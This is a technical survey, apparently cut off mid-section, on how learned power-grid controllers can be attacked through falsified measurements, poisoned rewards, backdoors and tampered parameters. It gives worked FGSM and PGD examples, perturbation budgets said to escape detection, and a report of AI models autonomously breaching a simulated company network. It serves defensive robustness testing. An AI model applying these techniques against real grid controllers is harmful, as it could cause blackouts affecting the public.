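# Robustness of learned power-grid controllers to manipulated inputs, training rewards and model parameters

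## How a learned grid controller works and where it can be attacked

A grid-control agent makes decisions about a power grid using a policy learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. The policy is a function that turns measurements of the grid into an action, such as disconnecting a line or raising a power station's output. Most of these agents exist only in simulation, but European grid operators help develop them because the decisions are getting harder to make by hand and conventional software often takes too long. A learned policy also brings its own security problem. Its rules are stored in a large set of numbers produced by training, rather than written by an engineer, and someone who can tamper with the measurements, the training or the numbers can change what the controller does.

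### The control task

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the local networks that serve homes and businesses. Its nodes are substations and its edges are lines. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists three constraints that control-centre operators must respect: every line must stay within its thermal limit, voltage must stay within a safe range, and generation must match consumption. An overloaded line heats up and sags towards the ground, and the overload can also ruin transformers and cables.

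Power divides among all the available paths in a grid according to the network's electrical properties, so nobody can send it down a chosen line. When one line drops out, its share moves to the others at once. If that pushes a second line over its limit, protection equipment may disconnect it too, and the power shifts again. A series of such disconnections is called a cascading failure, and it can end in a blackout.

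Operators guard against this with the N-1 rule: the grid must survive the loss of any one element. Suppose two identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, together carry 120. Each runs at 60 and nothing looks wrong. But if either line fails, the other has to take all 120, so the grid breaks the rule although no line has an overload. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, write the condition as

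$$\max_{o \in \mathcal{O}} |f_e^{(o)}| \le \bar{f}_e \quad \text{for every branch } e,$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the list of outages the operator plans for, $f_e^{(o)}$ is the flow on branch $e$ (a line or transformer) after outage $o$, and $\bar{f}_e$ is that branch's limit. Checking only the intact grid is the weaker N-0 standard.

When a line is heading for overload, operators usually redispatch, ordering some generators to produce more and others less. Germany's congestion management cost €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024, according to Westerbeck and colleagues. Changing the topology, meaning which elements connect to which, is cheaper. An operator can switch a line in or out, or split a substation. Lines, generators and loads in a substation attach to metal conductors called busbars, which act as one node of the network when joined. Separating them creates two nodes and forces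 power onto other paths. These changes need only remotely controlled circuit breakers, which grids already have and which can often withstand tens of thousands of operations, as Han, Xu and Hill (2026) point out in *Power Grid Topology Control*.

But switching makes the grid less secure, because each opened connection moves it further from the fully meshed state that operators understand best. There are also too many configurations for any program to search them all. For a test grid with 118 substations, *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) gives an upper bound of $2^{532}$ configurations, or about $10^{160}$, because each of the 372 ends of its 186 lines, 62 generators, 91 loads and 7 storage units can connect to either of two busbars. A learned policy does its heavy computing during training and then answers quickly, which is the main reason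 for wanting one.

Voltage control is a separate task. Controllers adjust the voltage targets of generators, the settings of transformers or the reactive power that solar inverters supply. Reactive power is the part of alternating-current power that swings back and forth without doing net work, and it strongly affects voltage. Researchers also train agents for this task, especially for local distribution networks. However, the best-known simulator for topology control handles voltage and the balance of supply and demand itself, so a good score there is no evidence that an agent can regulate voltage.

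### One five-minute step in Grid2Op

That simulator is Grid2Op, an open-source package from RTE, the French transmission operator. RTE started the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions in 2019 to draw machine-learning researchers to the problem, and they have run on Grid2Op since 2020. Grid2Op divides time into five-minute steps. An episode is a sequence of these steps, often covering a week or a month.

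The mathematical framework is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, the probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, a number that scores each step. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ gives the probability of choosing each action in the present state, where $\theta$ stands for the model parameters, the weights of a neural network.

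The documentation of Grid2Op breaks down what the simulator does between one decision and the next. With the agent's part added, a step runs like this:

1. The agent receives an observation: consumption, generation, the present connections, and the loading of each line, written $\rho$, which is the flow divided by the thermal limit. At $\rho = 1$ the line is at its limit. The observation normally leaves out future demand and the physical constants of the simulated equipment, so it is only a part of the true state.
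2. The policy picks an action. Grid2Op's *Parameters* page gives the default rules: an agent may reconfigure one substation and switch one line per step.
3. The simulator loads the next values of consumption and generation from prepared time series, then works out what each generator must produce after any redispatch. If the generators cannot physically do it, the episode ends there.
4. A power-flow solver computes the flows and voltages across the grid. If it finds no solution, the episode ends.
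5. The simulator imitates protection equipment. By default it cuts a line after two steps above the thermal limit, and it cuts a line at once if the flow exceeds a higher threshold. Then it goes back to the solver with those lines missing and checks again. This loop is the cascade in miniature. It has to stop eventually, because the grid has only so many lines to lose.
6. The simulator computes the reward and produces the next observation.

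In the competitions, an agent also loses if any load or generator is cut off from the grid. Survival time is the number of steps before failure.

The basic rules of this set-up correspond to N-0, since no line fails unless it overloads or maintenance takes it out. In 2020 the organisers added an opponent that cuts lines, and an agent trained without one may never have encountered a sudden outage. Entries in these competitions are also seldom bare neural networks. Van der Sar and colleagues found only one winning agent, from 2019, that worked without Grid2Op's function for simulating an action before taking it. Nearly all later entries take no action until the highest line loading passes an activation threshold, and most reconnect lost lines by a fixed rule. The agents that took second and third place in 2022 had no learned part. A tester therefore has to attack the network, rules and simulation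 checks together, because results for the network alone could overstate or understate the agent's robustness.

### What the agent learns to maximise

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, state the reward that the L2RPN environment made common:

$$r(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} C - c_{\text{operations}}(t) & \text{in normal operation,} \\ 0 & \text{after a blackout.} \end{cases}$$

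The operating cost is $c_{\text{operations}}(t) = \mathcal{E}_{\text{loss}}(t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{redispatch}}(t)$: the energy lost as heat in the lines, plus a charge proportional to how far generators moved from their previous output. Pan and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$ to 1. The constant $C$ equals the operating cost during a blackout, which is very high, so every step with the lights on earns something positive. Training looks for the parameters that maximise the expected sum

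$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

and many algorithms also discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. A policy-gradient method, the type Pan and colleagues use, lets the agent run for a while, estimates from the recorded rewards which small change in $\theta$ would raise $J$, makes that change and starts again.

The formula rewards keeping the grid running at low cost. It has no term for switching, so topology changes carry no penalty beyond any losses they add. It also has no term for the N-1 rule, so an agent can collect a high reward while the grid is one outage away from collapse, as long as that outage never happens during training.

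In practice, the reward depends on the code used. According to Grid2Op's *Reward* page, the creator of an environment picks a reward, and the user can replace it with another or write a new one. The default in many environments penalizes redispatch and losses, much like the formula above, but its value at a blackout is configurable, and the page's example sets it to −10. Pan and colleagues report a mean reward of −67.6 for one agent under random line cuts, but their formula never gives a negative value, so they must have used some other scaling for that figure. Rewards from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless each paper provides its reward code.

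The choice of reward can greatly affect how long a controller keeps the grid running. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained an agent modelled on AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by combining a neural network with a search through future moves, and changed only the reward. With a simple reward for surviving, the agent lasted 7,937 of 8,064 steps at its peak. With a composite reward that combined several objectives, it lasted 4,484. Both rewards were meant to describe good grid operation, so this drop occurred without any attack.

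### From the simulator to the control room

Training requires a model of the grid, time series of consumption and generation, and a reward. It runs for between about a hundred thousand and tens of millions of steps; Zetto and colleagues needed around 40 million for their AlphaZero agent. The trained agent is then saved to a file. In L2RPN Baselines' *Repository hosting reference baselines for the L2RPN challenge*, a collection of example agents, the training function takes a path for saving the agent and the evaluation function takes a path for loading it, so whatever parameters are at the loading path become the policy. To use the policy on a real grid, engineers would copy the parameters to a machine that receives live measurements and connect its output either to an operator's screen or to the equipment.

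In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) name four targets along this path: the state as the agent receives it, the reward function, the actions and the model.

| What the attacker alters | Where it is | When the change matters |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Between the measuring equipment and the policy | At each step while the false value lasts |
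| Actions | Between the policy's output and the switches or generators | At the step when the altered command arrives |
| Rewards | In the training code or the recorded training data | During training; the effect stays in the parameters afterwards |
| Parameters | In the saved file, in memory, or on the way from one machine to another | From loading until someone restores a good copy |

An attack on observations makes the agent respond to false readings without changing the grid itself. For example, the standard agent in the experiments of Zetto and colleagues acts only when a line's loading passes an activation threshold of 0.98. If the most heavily loaded line has an actual loading of 1.02 but its reading is 5% low, the agent receives 0.97 and does nothing. If the overload persists, protection disconnects the line about ten minutes later. Better training would not prevent this failure,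 because the trained policy does not run when the reading is below the threshold.

Forcing a line out of service is a different kind of attack. Pan and colleagues train an adversary that disconnects lines in the simulated grid. The observation correctly includes the outage, and the reward and parameters are unaltered. The attacker exploits the policy's poor response to an actual outage, which a storm could also cause.

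Who can reach these targets depends on where a company keeps them. Information technology (IT) is the company's ordinary servers, networks and workstations, which probably hold the training code and saved parameters. Operational technology (OT) is the systems that measure and control physical equipment, including sensors, relays, breakers and the remote-control system known as SCADA. Tjhay and colleagues reason that rewards and models sit in secured IT systems, from which staff can quickly restore or retrain them, and that actions sit in OT, which has high security standards, so they test only attacks on observations. The boundary is less clear once an agent is in use, because measurements must travel from OT to wherever the policy runs, and an agent with direct control needs a channel back.

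Most current designs make the agent an adviser rather than letting it operate the grid directly. In the procedure Tjhay and colleagues describe, a human dispatcher monitors the network at a five-minute resolution and decides when action is needed. The agent then recommends an action, along with its predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher accepts the recommendation, asks for an explanation, or uses conventional power-flow tools to look for another action. When a controller acts alone, no dispatcher reviews its output, so a corrupted output directly becomes a switching operation.

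Human review of an advisory agent is a barrier to bad actions, but its strength depends on whether the dispatcher has independent measurements and enough time. If the dispatcher's screen and power-flow tools use the same measurements as the agent, a false reading that misleads the agent will also make its advice look sensible. Westerbeck and colleagues report that German operators spend about 45 minutes on manual topology planning and Belgian operators aim for less than 30. They conclude that software must deliver proposals within 15 minutes if people are to review them properly. Those figures are for planning ahead of time, and a dispatcher who gets a new recommendation every five minutes has far less opportunity to question it.

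### How far such agents have come by 2026

Agents have little room for improvement on the small test grid of the first competition. The best agent of Zetto and colleagues survived 98.43% of a simulated four weeks, averaged over the peak scores of four runs. A strong policy-gradient agent survived 91.8%, doing nothing gave 10.5%, and a basic agent of another common type survived 1.1%. But this grid has only 14 substations and 20 lines, while real transmission networks have thousands of nodes.

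The topology-control tools closest to daily use don't rely on a learned policy. GridOptions, a tool from the Dutch operator TenneT, suggests topologies using ordinary load-flow calculations. As of early 2025 it covered eight substations and worked only for the day ahead, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025). A system from Westerbeck and colleagues, partly based at the Belgian-German grid company Elia Group, mutates topologies at random on graphics processors, keeps the good ones and checks them with a full power-flow calculation. In May 2026 planners at two European operators were evaluating it. It leaves out dynamic stability and short-circuit studies, which the operators must do themselves where necessary. Such a system has no training rewards to attack, but false measurements could still distort its results.

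AI4REALNET, a European research project that runs until March 2027 and has RTE and TenneT among its partners, is probably the most advanced public effort on learned agents. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report covering the year to September 2025, describes a framework that allows for full human control, joint learning by people and machines, or full control by AI. The testing it describes takes place in digital environments and includes simulated cyberattacks. *AINETUS*, Bessa's presentation to the open-source foundation LF Energy in early 2026, showed several reinforcement-learning agents inside an assistant for operators, with humans remaining accountable. The project planned to combine its components in April 2026 on a virtual machine at RTE, as a test installation outside the control room. None of these projects has reported a learned policy operating switches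 on a live transmission grid.

Control centres are adopting other kinds of AI sooner than learned controllers. The California Independent System Operator's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes a pilot that uses large language models to help process maintenance requests, and the research institute EPRI (2026) offers a tool that answers plain-English questions about alarms. Neither chooses switching actions, so we can learn little from them about the safety of an agent that does.

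Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026), in *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, call real-time topology optimisation impractical for operators because there are so many possible configurations. They propose that operators select a few good topologies in advance for different wind and load conditions. A learned policy addresses part of this objection by moving the computation into training, but it does not address their other concern, the operational risk of making switching decisions in real time. Restricting a controller to a short list of topologies that engineers have already checked would also limit the effect of manipulation, because the worst it could do would be to choose one of them at the wrong time.

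## Deciding which attacks to test for

The result of a robustness test depends heavily on which attacker the tester assumes. Security engineers describe the attacker in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they can reach, what they know, how much they may change and when they act. Most studies of grid-control agents assume an attacker who can falsify only observations. That is a sensible place to start, but the reasons researchers give for not testing other attacks don't hold for every operator.

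### Writing a threat model

The goal comes first, because it decides what counts as a successful attack. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, describe two goals for someone who falsifies measurements. One is to distort the agent's action as much as possible:

$$\max_{\delta(t)} \; d\big(\pi(s(t)+\delta(t)),\, \pi(s(t))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta(t)\|_p \le \epsilon$$

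Here $s(t)$ is the true measurements, $\delta(t)$ is what the attacker adds to them, and $d$ is the difference between two outputs of the policy $\pi$. The attacker's other goal is to push the grid towards a chosen state, such as an unsafe frequency at one node. A tester should usually care more about this goal, because an attack can change most of an agent's actions and still do little harm. For example, several different switching actions may relieve the same overloaded line.

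Attackers may also want money or information. *Threat analysis of a reinforcement learning trading algorithm* (Patel, 2021) looks at proposed agents that would buy and sell energy for households and companies. Possible goals for an attacker include moving prices, extorting a ransom, blacking out a region and stealing the algorithm. Manipulating one trading agent could be enough to extort its owner, but causing a blackout would require manipulating many. A transmission operator doesn't have the protection of many separate agents, because one agent may act for a whole network.

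Access is what the attacker can read or alter. Chen and colleagues model an attacker that can change readings but not the grid itself. In Pan and colleagues' work, the attacker cuts power lines chosen from a fixed list and cannot change readings.

Knowledge is usually either white-box, where the attacker has the policy's parameters, or black-box, where they don't. But black-box attackers can still know a lot. Both Chen and colleagues and Tjhay and colleagues let theirs query the policy, which means feeding it an observation and seeing the output. The attacker nudges each measurement up and down by a small amount $h$ to estimate its influence on the attack objective $L$:

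$$\hat{g}_i \approx \frac{L(s + h e_i) - L(s - h e_i)}{2h}$$

The vector $e_i$ selects the $i$-th measurement. Each estimate takes two queries per measurement, so an observation with 500 values needs 1,000 queries, and the attack may repeat the estimate several times per step. An attacker could not make these queries just by watching a control room, and would need a copy of the policy or a way to send it invented observations. If the policy runs inside a well-secured IT system, a black-box attack of this kind assumes a breach that the same papers treat as unlikely. The alternative is to develop the attack on a substitute policy. Pan and colleagues found that line-cutting attacks learned against one agent also worked against others.

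The perturbation budget needs a justification. Tjhay and colleagues cap the changes made by one of their simulated attackers at 10% of each value. They take this figure from earlier work, which stated that AC state estimation, which grid operators use to reconcile measurements, cannot detect changes up to that size. A few percentage points matter because, with an activation threshold of 0.98, a 5% budget can hide an actual loading of up to 1.03, and a 10% budget can hide almost 1.09. Chen and colleagues also allow a budget that counts how many measurements the attacker changes ($p = 0$ in the formula), which suits an attacker who controls a few sensors completely.

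Attacks differ in when they occur. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish attacks during training from attacks on a finished agent. Once the agent is in use, an attacker may falsify every reading or wait to do so until an evening when the grid is heavily loaded.

In one short but complete threat model, an employee of the company that trains the agent wants it to open a particular line whenever demand is high. The employee knows the training algorithm and can edit the reward code, but has no access to the utility's systems, can alter at most 1% of the rewards, and can act only during the last training run before delivery. The tester can then relax these limits one at a time in a simulation to see when the agent fails.

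### Why most studies test only observations

Tjhay and colleagues rely on secure IT systems and quick recovery to protect rewards and parameters. Chen and colleagues reason that an attacker would manipulate the measurements instead, because operators often keep a secure copy of the control algorithm and manufacturers often treat their control logic as a trade secret. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) also concerns attacks on measurements.

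Manipulated observations are a good place to start. Real grids produce missing and wrong data even when nobody attacks them, so the test is useful either way. The measuring equipment is also spread over many sites, some of them unmanned. Testing observations also takes less computation, because one trained agent can be tested on thousands of false readings, whereas each reward-poisoning test needs at least one new training run.

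Tjhay and colleagues introduce their work with Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which calls for measures against false inputs, manipulated training data and manipulated pre-trained components. A test of false inputs provides evidence on only part of that list.

The argument for not testing attacks on rewards and parameters assumes that the systems are hard to enter, staff would notice tampering, a clean copy exists, and retraining produces a clean agent. If an attacker does get in, restoring the copy or retraining helps only after staff notice the tampering, so the argument then depends mostly on detection.

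### Getting into the systems

The training system is generally harder to reach than a sensor. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025), a paper on backdoors in reinforcement learning generally, says that earlier attacks assumed impractical abilities, such as infiltrating secure training pipelines and reverse-engineering proprietary code. It then presents attacks that work through one component of the agent or after training has finished. These attacks need much less access, and an outside supplier may already have it.

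Insiders can attack without breaking in. The engineers who write the reward or upload new parameters have permission to do so, and a firewall cannot separate their honest changes from dishonest ones.

Outsiders also get into energy companies' systems. In February 2023 Volt Typhoon, a hacking group affiliated with China, entered the systems of a combined electric and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The utility noticed just before Thanksgiving, according to WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon's Breach* (2025). MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack* credits the separation between the utility's networks with keeping the intruders out of its OT. That separation would have protected an agent's switching commands, but it would have done much less to protect training code and parameters on the IT side, where the intruders spent more than 300 days.

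CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes attacks on both IT and OT at more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant in Poland on 29 December 2025. At the plant, the attackers had obtained privileged accounts and could move freely through the company's systems, but security software blocked their data-destroying program. At the farms, they damaged the equipment that connects each site to the distribution operator. This cut off remote control, but generation continued and the grid stayed stable. An agent working for that operator would have lost both measurements from these sites and control of them.

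The Littleton and Polish cases are evidence about the security of companies that might one day run grid-control agents, but neither case was an attack on such an agent.

AI models could make intrusions cheaper. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had compromised a hardened simulated company network without human help, by routes its designers had not planted. The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a simulated commercial research company and has nothing to do with power grids. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research domain, which is roughly where a utility might keep its training code. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity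 simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

This doesn't prove that the models could do the same to a real utility. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it didn't give them login credentials. The result is therefore better evidence about an attacker who already has some access to internal systems, perhaps through a supplier, than about one who starts from the internet. The test also didn't include a grid-control agent.

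The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the simulated network's security design, nevertheless thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. The simulated network may have been more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre expects models that anyone can download to reach similar ability during 2027, and advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. That advice would also cover the assumptions of Chen and colleagues and of Tjhay and colleagues.

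### Noticing the tampering

Ordinary acceptance tests will catch crude tampering, such as scrambled parameters or a reward poisoned so badly that the agent keeps blacking out the simulated grid.

A careful attacker would preserve the agent's normal behaviour. *SleeperNets* (2024) describes a backdoor attack that lets the agent learn a near-optimal policy for its ordinary task, so good performance on clean inputs is no evidence that nobody tampered with the training.

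Staff might still catch the intruder even if they can't see anything wrong with the agent, but the record on this is mixed. At the large Polish plant, the security software stopped the final attack, but CERT Polska found signs of suspicious activity going back to between March and July 2025. At the wind and solar farms, investigators lacked complete logs from the compromised network devices because of the attackers' destruction. At a second, smaller plant, the attackers shut down a steam turbine. The operators responded promptly and customers kept their heat, but investigators needed more than three months to establish how the attackers had got in, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). A policy that makes one bad recommendation on a few evenings a year is much easier to overlook than a stopped turbine, especially if dispatchers already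 expect occasional mistakes.

An agent that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If tampering went unnoticed for 300 days, as the intruders at Littleton did, it could affect 86,400 decisions. Whether staff then take an hour or a day to restore a clean copy hardly matters by comparison.

### Keeping a clean copy

A verified clean copy limits the damage if someone alters the parameters after training, because staff can replace them without working out what the change did. But it doesn't stop anyone from changing the parameters in use, so Chen and colleagues are wrong to treat it as a reason why the model is hard to compromise.

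The clean copy also has to be older than the tampering. Suppose an operator retrains every month and keeps the last six versions. If someone poisons the training in January and staff find out in October, all six saved versions will date from after the poisoning. An insider who approves new versions could also file a tampered one as the clean copy.

When a supplier delivers the trained agent, the utility's copy will contain any tampering that occurred before or during delivery. Trade secrecy may keep attackers from studying the control logic, but it also keeps the utility from inspecting the agent.

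Operators also have to use the protections they have. CERT Polska found that some of the controllers the attackers damaged in Poland could check the digital signature of new firmware, the built-in software that runs the device, but nobody had turned the check on at any of them. Recovery can also be slow. Some services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were still offline a week after what the prime minister called an "AI-enabled" cyberattack, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. The department's systems are very different from a utility's, so this is weak evidence about how long it would take to replace a single policy file.

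Someone who has stolen a controller's parameters can take their time preparing white-box attacks against it. Restoring the same policy from a backup leaves it just as exposed, so the operator would have to train a different one.

### Retraining

Retraining removes the effects of tampering only if the source of the tampering is gone. Patel lists public machine-learning libraries, public simulators and the machines that run them as places where an attacker could interfere with training. A modified simulator could feed the agent false inputs or miscalculate its reward. Researchers who build grid-control agents also share code, through Grid2Op and collections of example agents. If someone slipped a malicious change into a shared package, retraining with the same version would reproduce the fault. This is a general risk of sharing code, not an incident that has occurred with Grid2Op.

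Each round of retraining gives an attacker another chance to interfere. Retraining can also turn an attack on observations into an attack on rewards. If an operator retrains on live data and calculates the penalty for energy losses from field measurements, anyone who falsifies those measurements also changes the reward, without needing access to the secure IT system. This doesn't happen in a pure simulation, where the program calculates the reward from the true simulated state.

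When several sites train a controller through federated learning, each site trains on its own data and shares model updates instead of the data. Every site can legitimately influence the result, so one dishonest or compromised site could spoil it, and could do so again whenever the group retrains. *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies federated learning to microgrids, small local networks that can run separately from the main grid, and includes tests on a real-time test bed. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026) presents a design meant to withstand "Byzantine" participants, the usual term for members of a network who may behave maliciously.

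*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) advises developers to isolate their training systems to make access exceedingly difficult for attackers. This suggests that secure training is achievable, but someone has to isolate the systems and verify the isolation, and a threat model shouldn't assume training is secure without that check.

### Choosing the tests

Every test plan should include false observations. How much effort to spend testing for manipulated rewards and parameters depends on how the operator builds and maintains the agent. An operator can reasonably give these attacks less attention if it trains the agent once, in-house, on an isolated machine with checked software, and keeps a copy that no single employee can overwrite. This is much harder to justify if the operator buys a trained agent, retrains it on a schedule or shares the training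 with other companies.

| Attack | Access needed | Moment of attack | Visible sign | Does a clean copy cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False observations | A sensor, or any link or computer that passes its readings to the policy | During use | Readings that conflict with other measurements; perhaps none if the changes are small | No, the policy was never altered |
| Forced line outage | A way to disconnect the line | During use | The outage itself | No |
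| Altered actions | The link between the policy and the equipment | During use | Equipment that doesn't match the agent's command | No |
| Reward poisoning | Reward code, simulator or training data | Training or retraining | Worse clean performance if the attack is crude; otherwise perhaps none | Only if the copy predates the poisoning |
| Backdoor | The training process, a supplied component or the finished policy | Training, delivery or later | Often none until the trigger appears | Only if a copy without the backdoor exists |
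| Parameter attack | The stored file, the computer's memory or a transfer between machines | After training | A mismatch with the verified copy; erratic actions if the attack is crude | Yes, once staff notice and close the way in |
| Theft of the policy | Permission to read the file, or many queries | Any time after training begins | Unusual queries or file transfers; often none | No |

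## Testing against false measurements and forced line outages

Researchers use the phrase "adversarial attack" both for falsifying an agent's readings and for cutting lines, but the two need separate tests. If $s_t$ is the true state, $\delta_t$ is the error the attacker adds and $s_t^{-\ell}$ is the state after line $\ell$ goes out, then

$$\text{false measurements:}\quad a_t = \pi(s_t + \delta_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

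$$\text{forced outage:}\quad a_t = \pi(s_t^{-\ell}), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t^{-\ell}, a_t)$$

When measurements are falsified, the simulator still computes the next step from the true grid state, so the attack does harm only by changing the agent's actions. A controller that never acted would score the same with or without the attack. A forced line outage makes the grid harder to run whatever the agent does, and after some outages no controller could keep it running. If a test combines both attacks and survival time falls, the result doesn't show whether the operator should protect its measurements or train the agent on more outages.

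### How an attacker calculates false readings

The usual perturbation budget limits the error $\delta_i$ in each reading separately, so that $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon$ for every measurement $i$, or $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ for short. Random errors within that budget mostly cancel out. An attacker who has the policy's parameters can instead choose errors that all push the same way by using the gradient $\nabla_s L(s)$, which gives the rate at which the attack objective $L$ rises with each reading.

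The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from research on image classifiers, moves every reading by the full budget in whichever direction raises $L$:

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(s)\big)$$

Suppose an agent watches the loadings of two lines, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and reconfigures a substation whenever

$$g = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - 1.10$$

is positive. A high loading on line 1 calls for action, and a low loading on line 2 means it has room for more power. The true loadings are 0.95 and 0.80, so $g = 0.15$ and the agent acts. The attacker wants it to wait and therefore sets $L = -g$, which has the gradient $(-3, 2)$. With a budget of 0.06, FGSM lowers the first reading to 0.89 and raises the second to 0.86. Now $g = -0.15$, and the agent waits while line 1 stays at 0.95. If both readings had simply been 0.06 too high, $g$ would have been 0.21 and the agent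 would still have acted.

Real policies can take hundreds of measurements, which helps the attacker. If a score depends on 500 readings with a weight of 0.1 each, an FGSM attack that changes each reading by 0.01 moves the score by 0.5. Independent random errors drawn uniformly from the same range typically move it by about 0.013. A test that uses only random noise can therefore make a fragile agent look safe.

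In a neural network the gradient itself changes as the readings change, and FGSM calculates it only once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates after each one:

$$s^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(s^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(s^{(k)})\big)\Big)$$

The operator $\Pi_\epsilon$ takes any reading that has gone over budget and moves it back to the limit.

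FGSM and PGD give different results if, in the same example, raising the second reading by $v$ adds $2v - 50v^2$ to $L$ rather than $2v$. The slope is still 2 at the start, so FGSM raises this reading by the full 0.06, but that now lowers $L$ by 0.06. The change to the first reading adds 0.18, for a total of 0.12, which isn't enough to overcome the original $g$ of 0.15. PGD with steps of 0.02 stops changing the second reading after one step, because the slope there is zero, and keeps lowering the first until that change reaches the 0.06 limit. The total is then 0.20, so the agent waits, and PGD has succeeded with a smaller error than FGSM used.

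Calculating false readings is fast enough for large tests. Even without the model's parameters, Chen and colleagues needed less than half a second per time step to estimate the gradient through queries and construct them.

### What the false readings do to the grid

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) tests both methods against a learned voltage controller on the IEEE 123-bus network, a standard model of a local distribution grid, with 20 solar installations. The agent sets solar inverters, capacitor banks, transformer taps and batteries once an hour. The attacker has the agent's parameters and can change every voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal voltage. The false readings push the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value, the agent's estimate of long-run reward. The results cover 50 simulated days, and a violation means a bus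 is more than 5% from nominal voltage.

| | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Violations per hourly step | 0.54 | 2.50 | 4.53 |
| Mean reward per simulated day | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| Average fall in Q-value | – | 0.93 | 1.88 |
| Altered readings that reach the limit | – | 92.1% | 43.9% |

PGD caused 81% more violations than FGSM, although fewer than half of its false readings used the whole budget. Chung and Zhang attribute the difference to PGD's repeated corrections following the agent's value estimates more closely, which fits the larger fall in Q-value.

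But FGSM reduced the reward more than PGD did, and this explanation doesn't account for that. The reward subtracts penalties for voltage deviations, equipment operation and power losses. FGSM may have made the agent operate equipment more often or waste more energy, or it may have caused fewer but larger voltage deviations. Chung and Zhang don't publish the three penalties separately, so we can't tell which. Ranking the two attacks by reward would make FGSM look worse, even though PGD caused far more voltage violations. Testers should therefore count violations of each operating limit separately from the reward.

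The experiment also allows very large errors. A change of 0.1 is twice the permitted voltage deviation, so a bus at nominal voltage can appear to be at 0.90 or 1.10. A controller that had only those readings would be right to respond strongly. The experiment is good evidence about an attacker who controls all the voltage measurements, but not about how the agent would handle errors of 1% or 2%. Chung and Zhang also didn't test random errors of the same size, so the table cannot show how much of the damage comes from the attacker's choice of errors rather than their size.

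The attacker's goal can matter more than the size of the errors. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control*, Wan, Zeng and Sun (2022) attacked an agent that disconnects some customers after a fault so that the voltage can recover. Conventional gradient attacks lowered its reward from about −2,300 to between −5,700 and −9,500, but voltage recovery was hardly any worse, with the measure of bad recovery rising from 0.007 to 0.009. The researchers then designed attacks to make the agent disconnect nobody. With the same average error size, these lowered the reward to between −17,200 and −27,200 and raised the measure of bad recovery to between 0.27 and 0.39.

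*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* found something similar for an agent that controls a building's battery. One attack changed about 99% of the agent's actions but barely raised electricity use. The most harmful attack more than tripled electricity use, but it needed obvious distortions, such as temperature readings wrong by several degrees. In 2025, Tjhay and colleagues built simulated attackers into a broader method for measuring robustness.

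Errors can also keep doing harm after the attacker stops. Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui (2026), in *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, tested learned frequency control on the IEEE 39-bus system, a model of a transmission grid, which they divided into three areas with one agent each. For small errors, the change in an agent's output is roughly

$$\Delta a \approx J_\mu(o)\,\delta,$$

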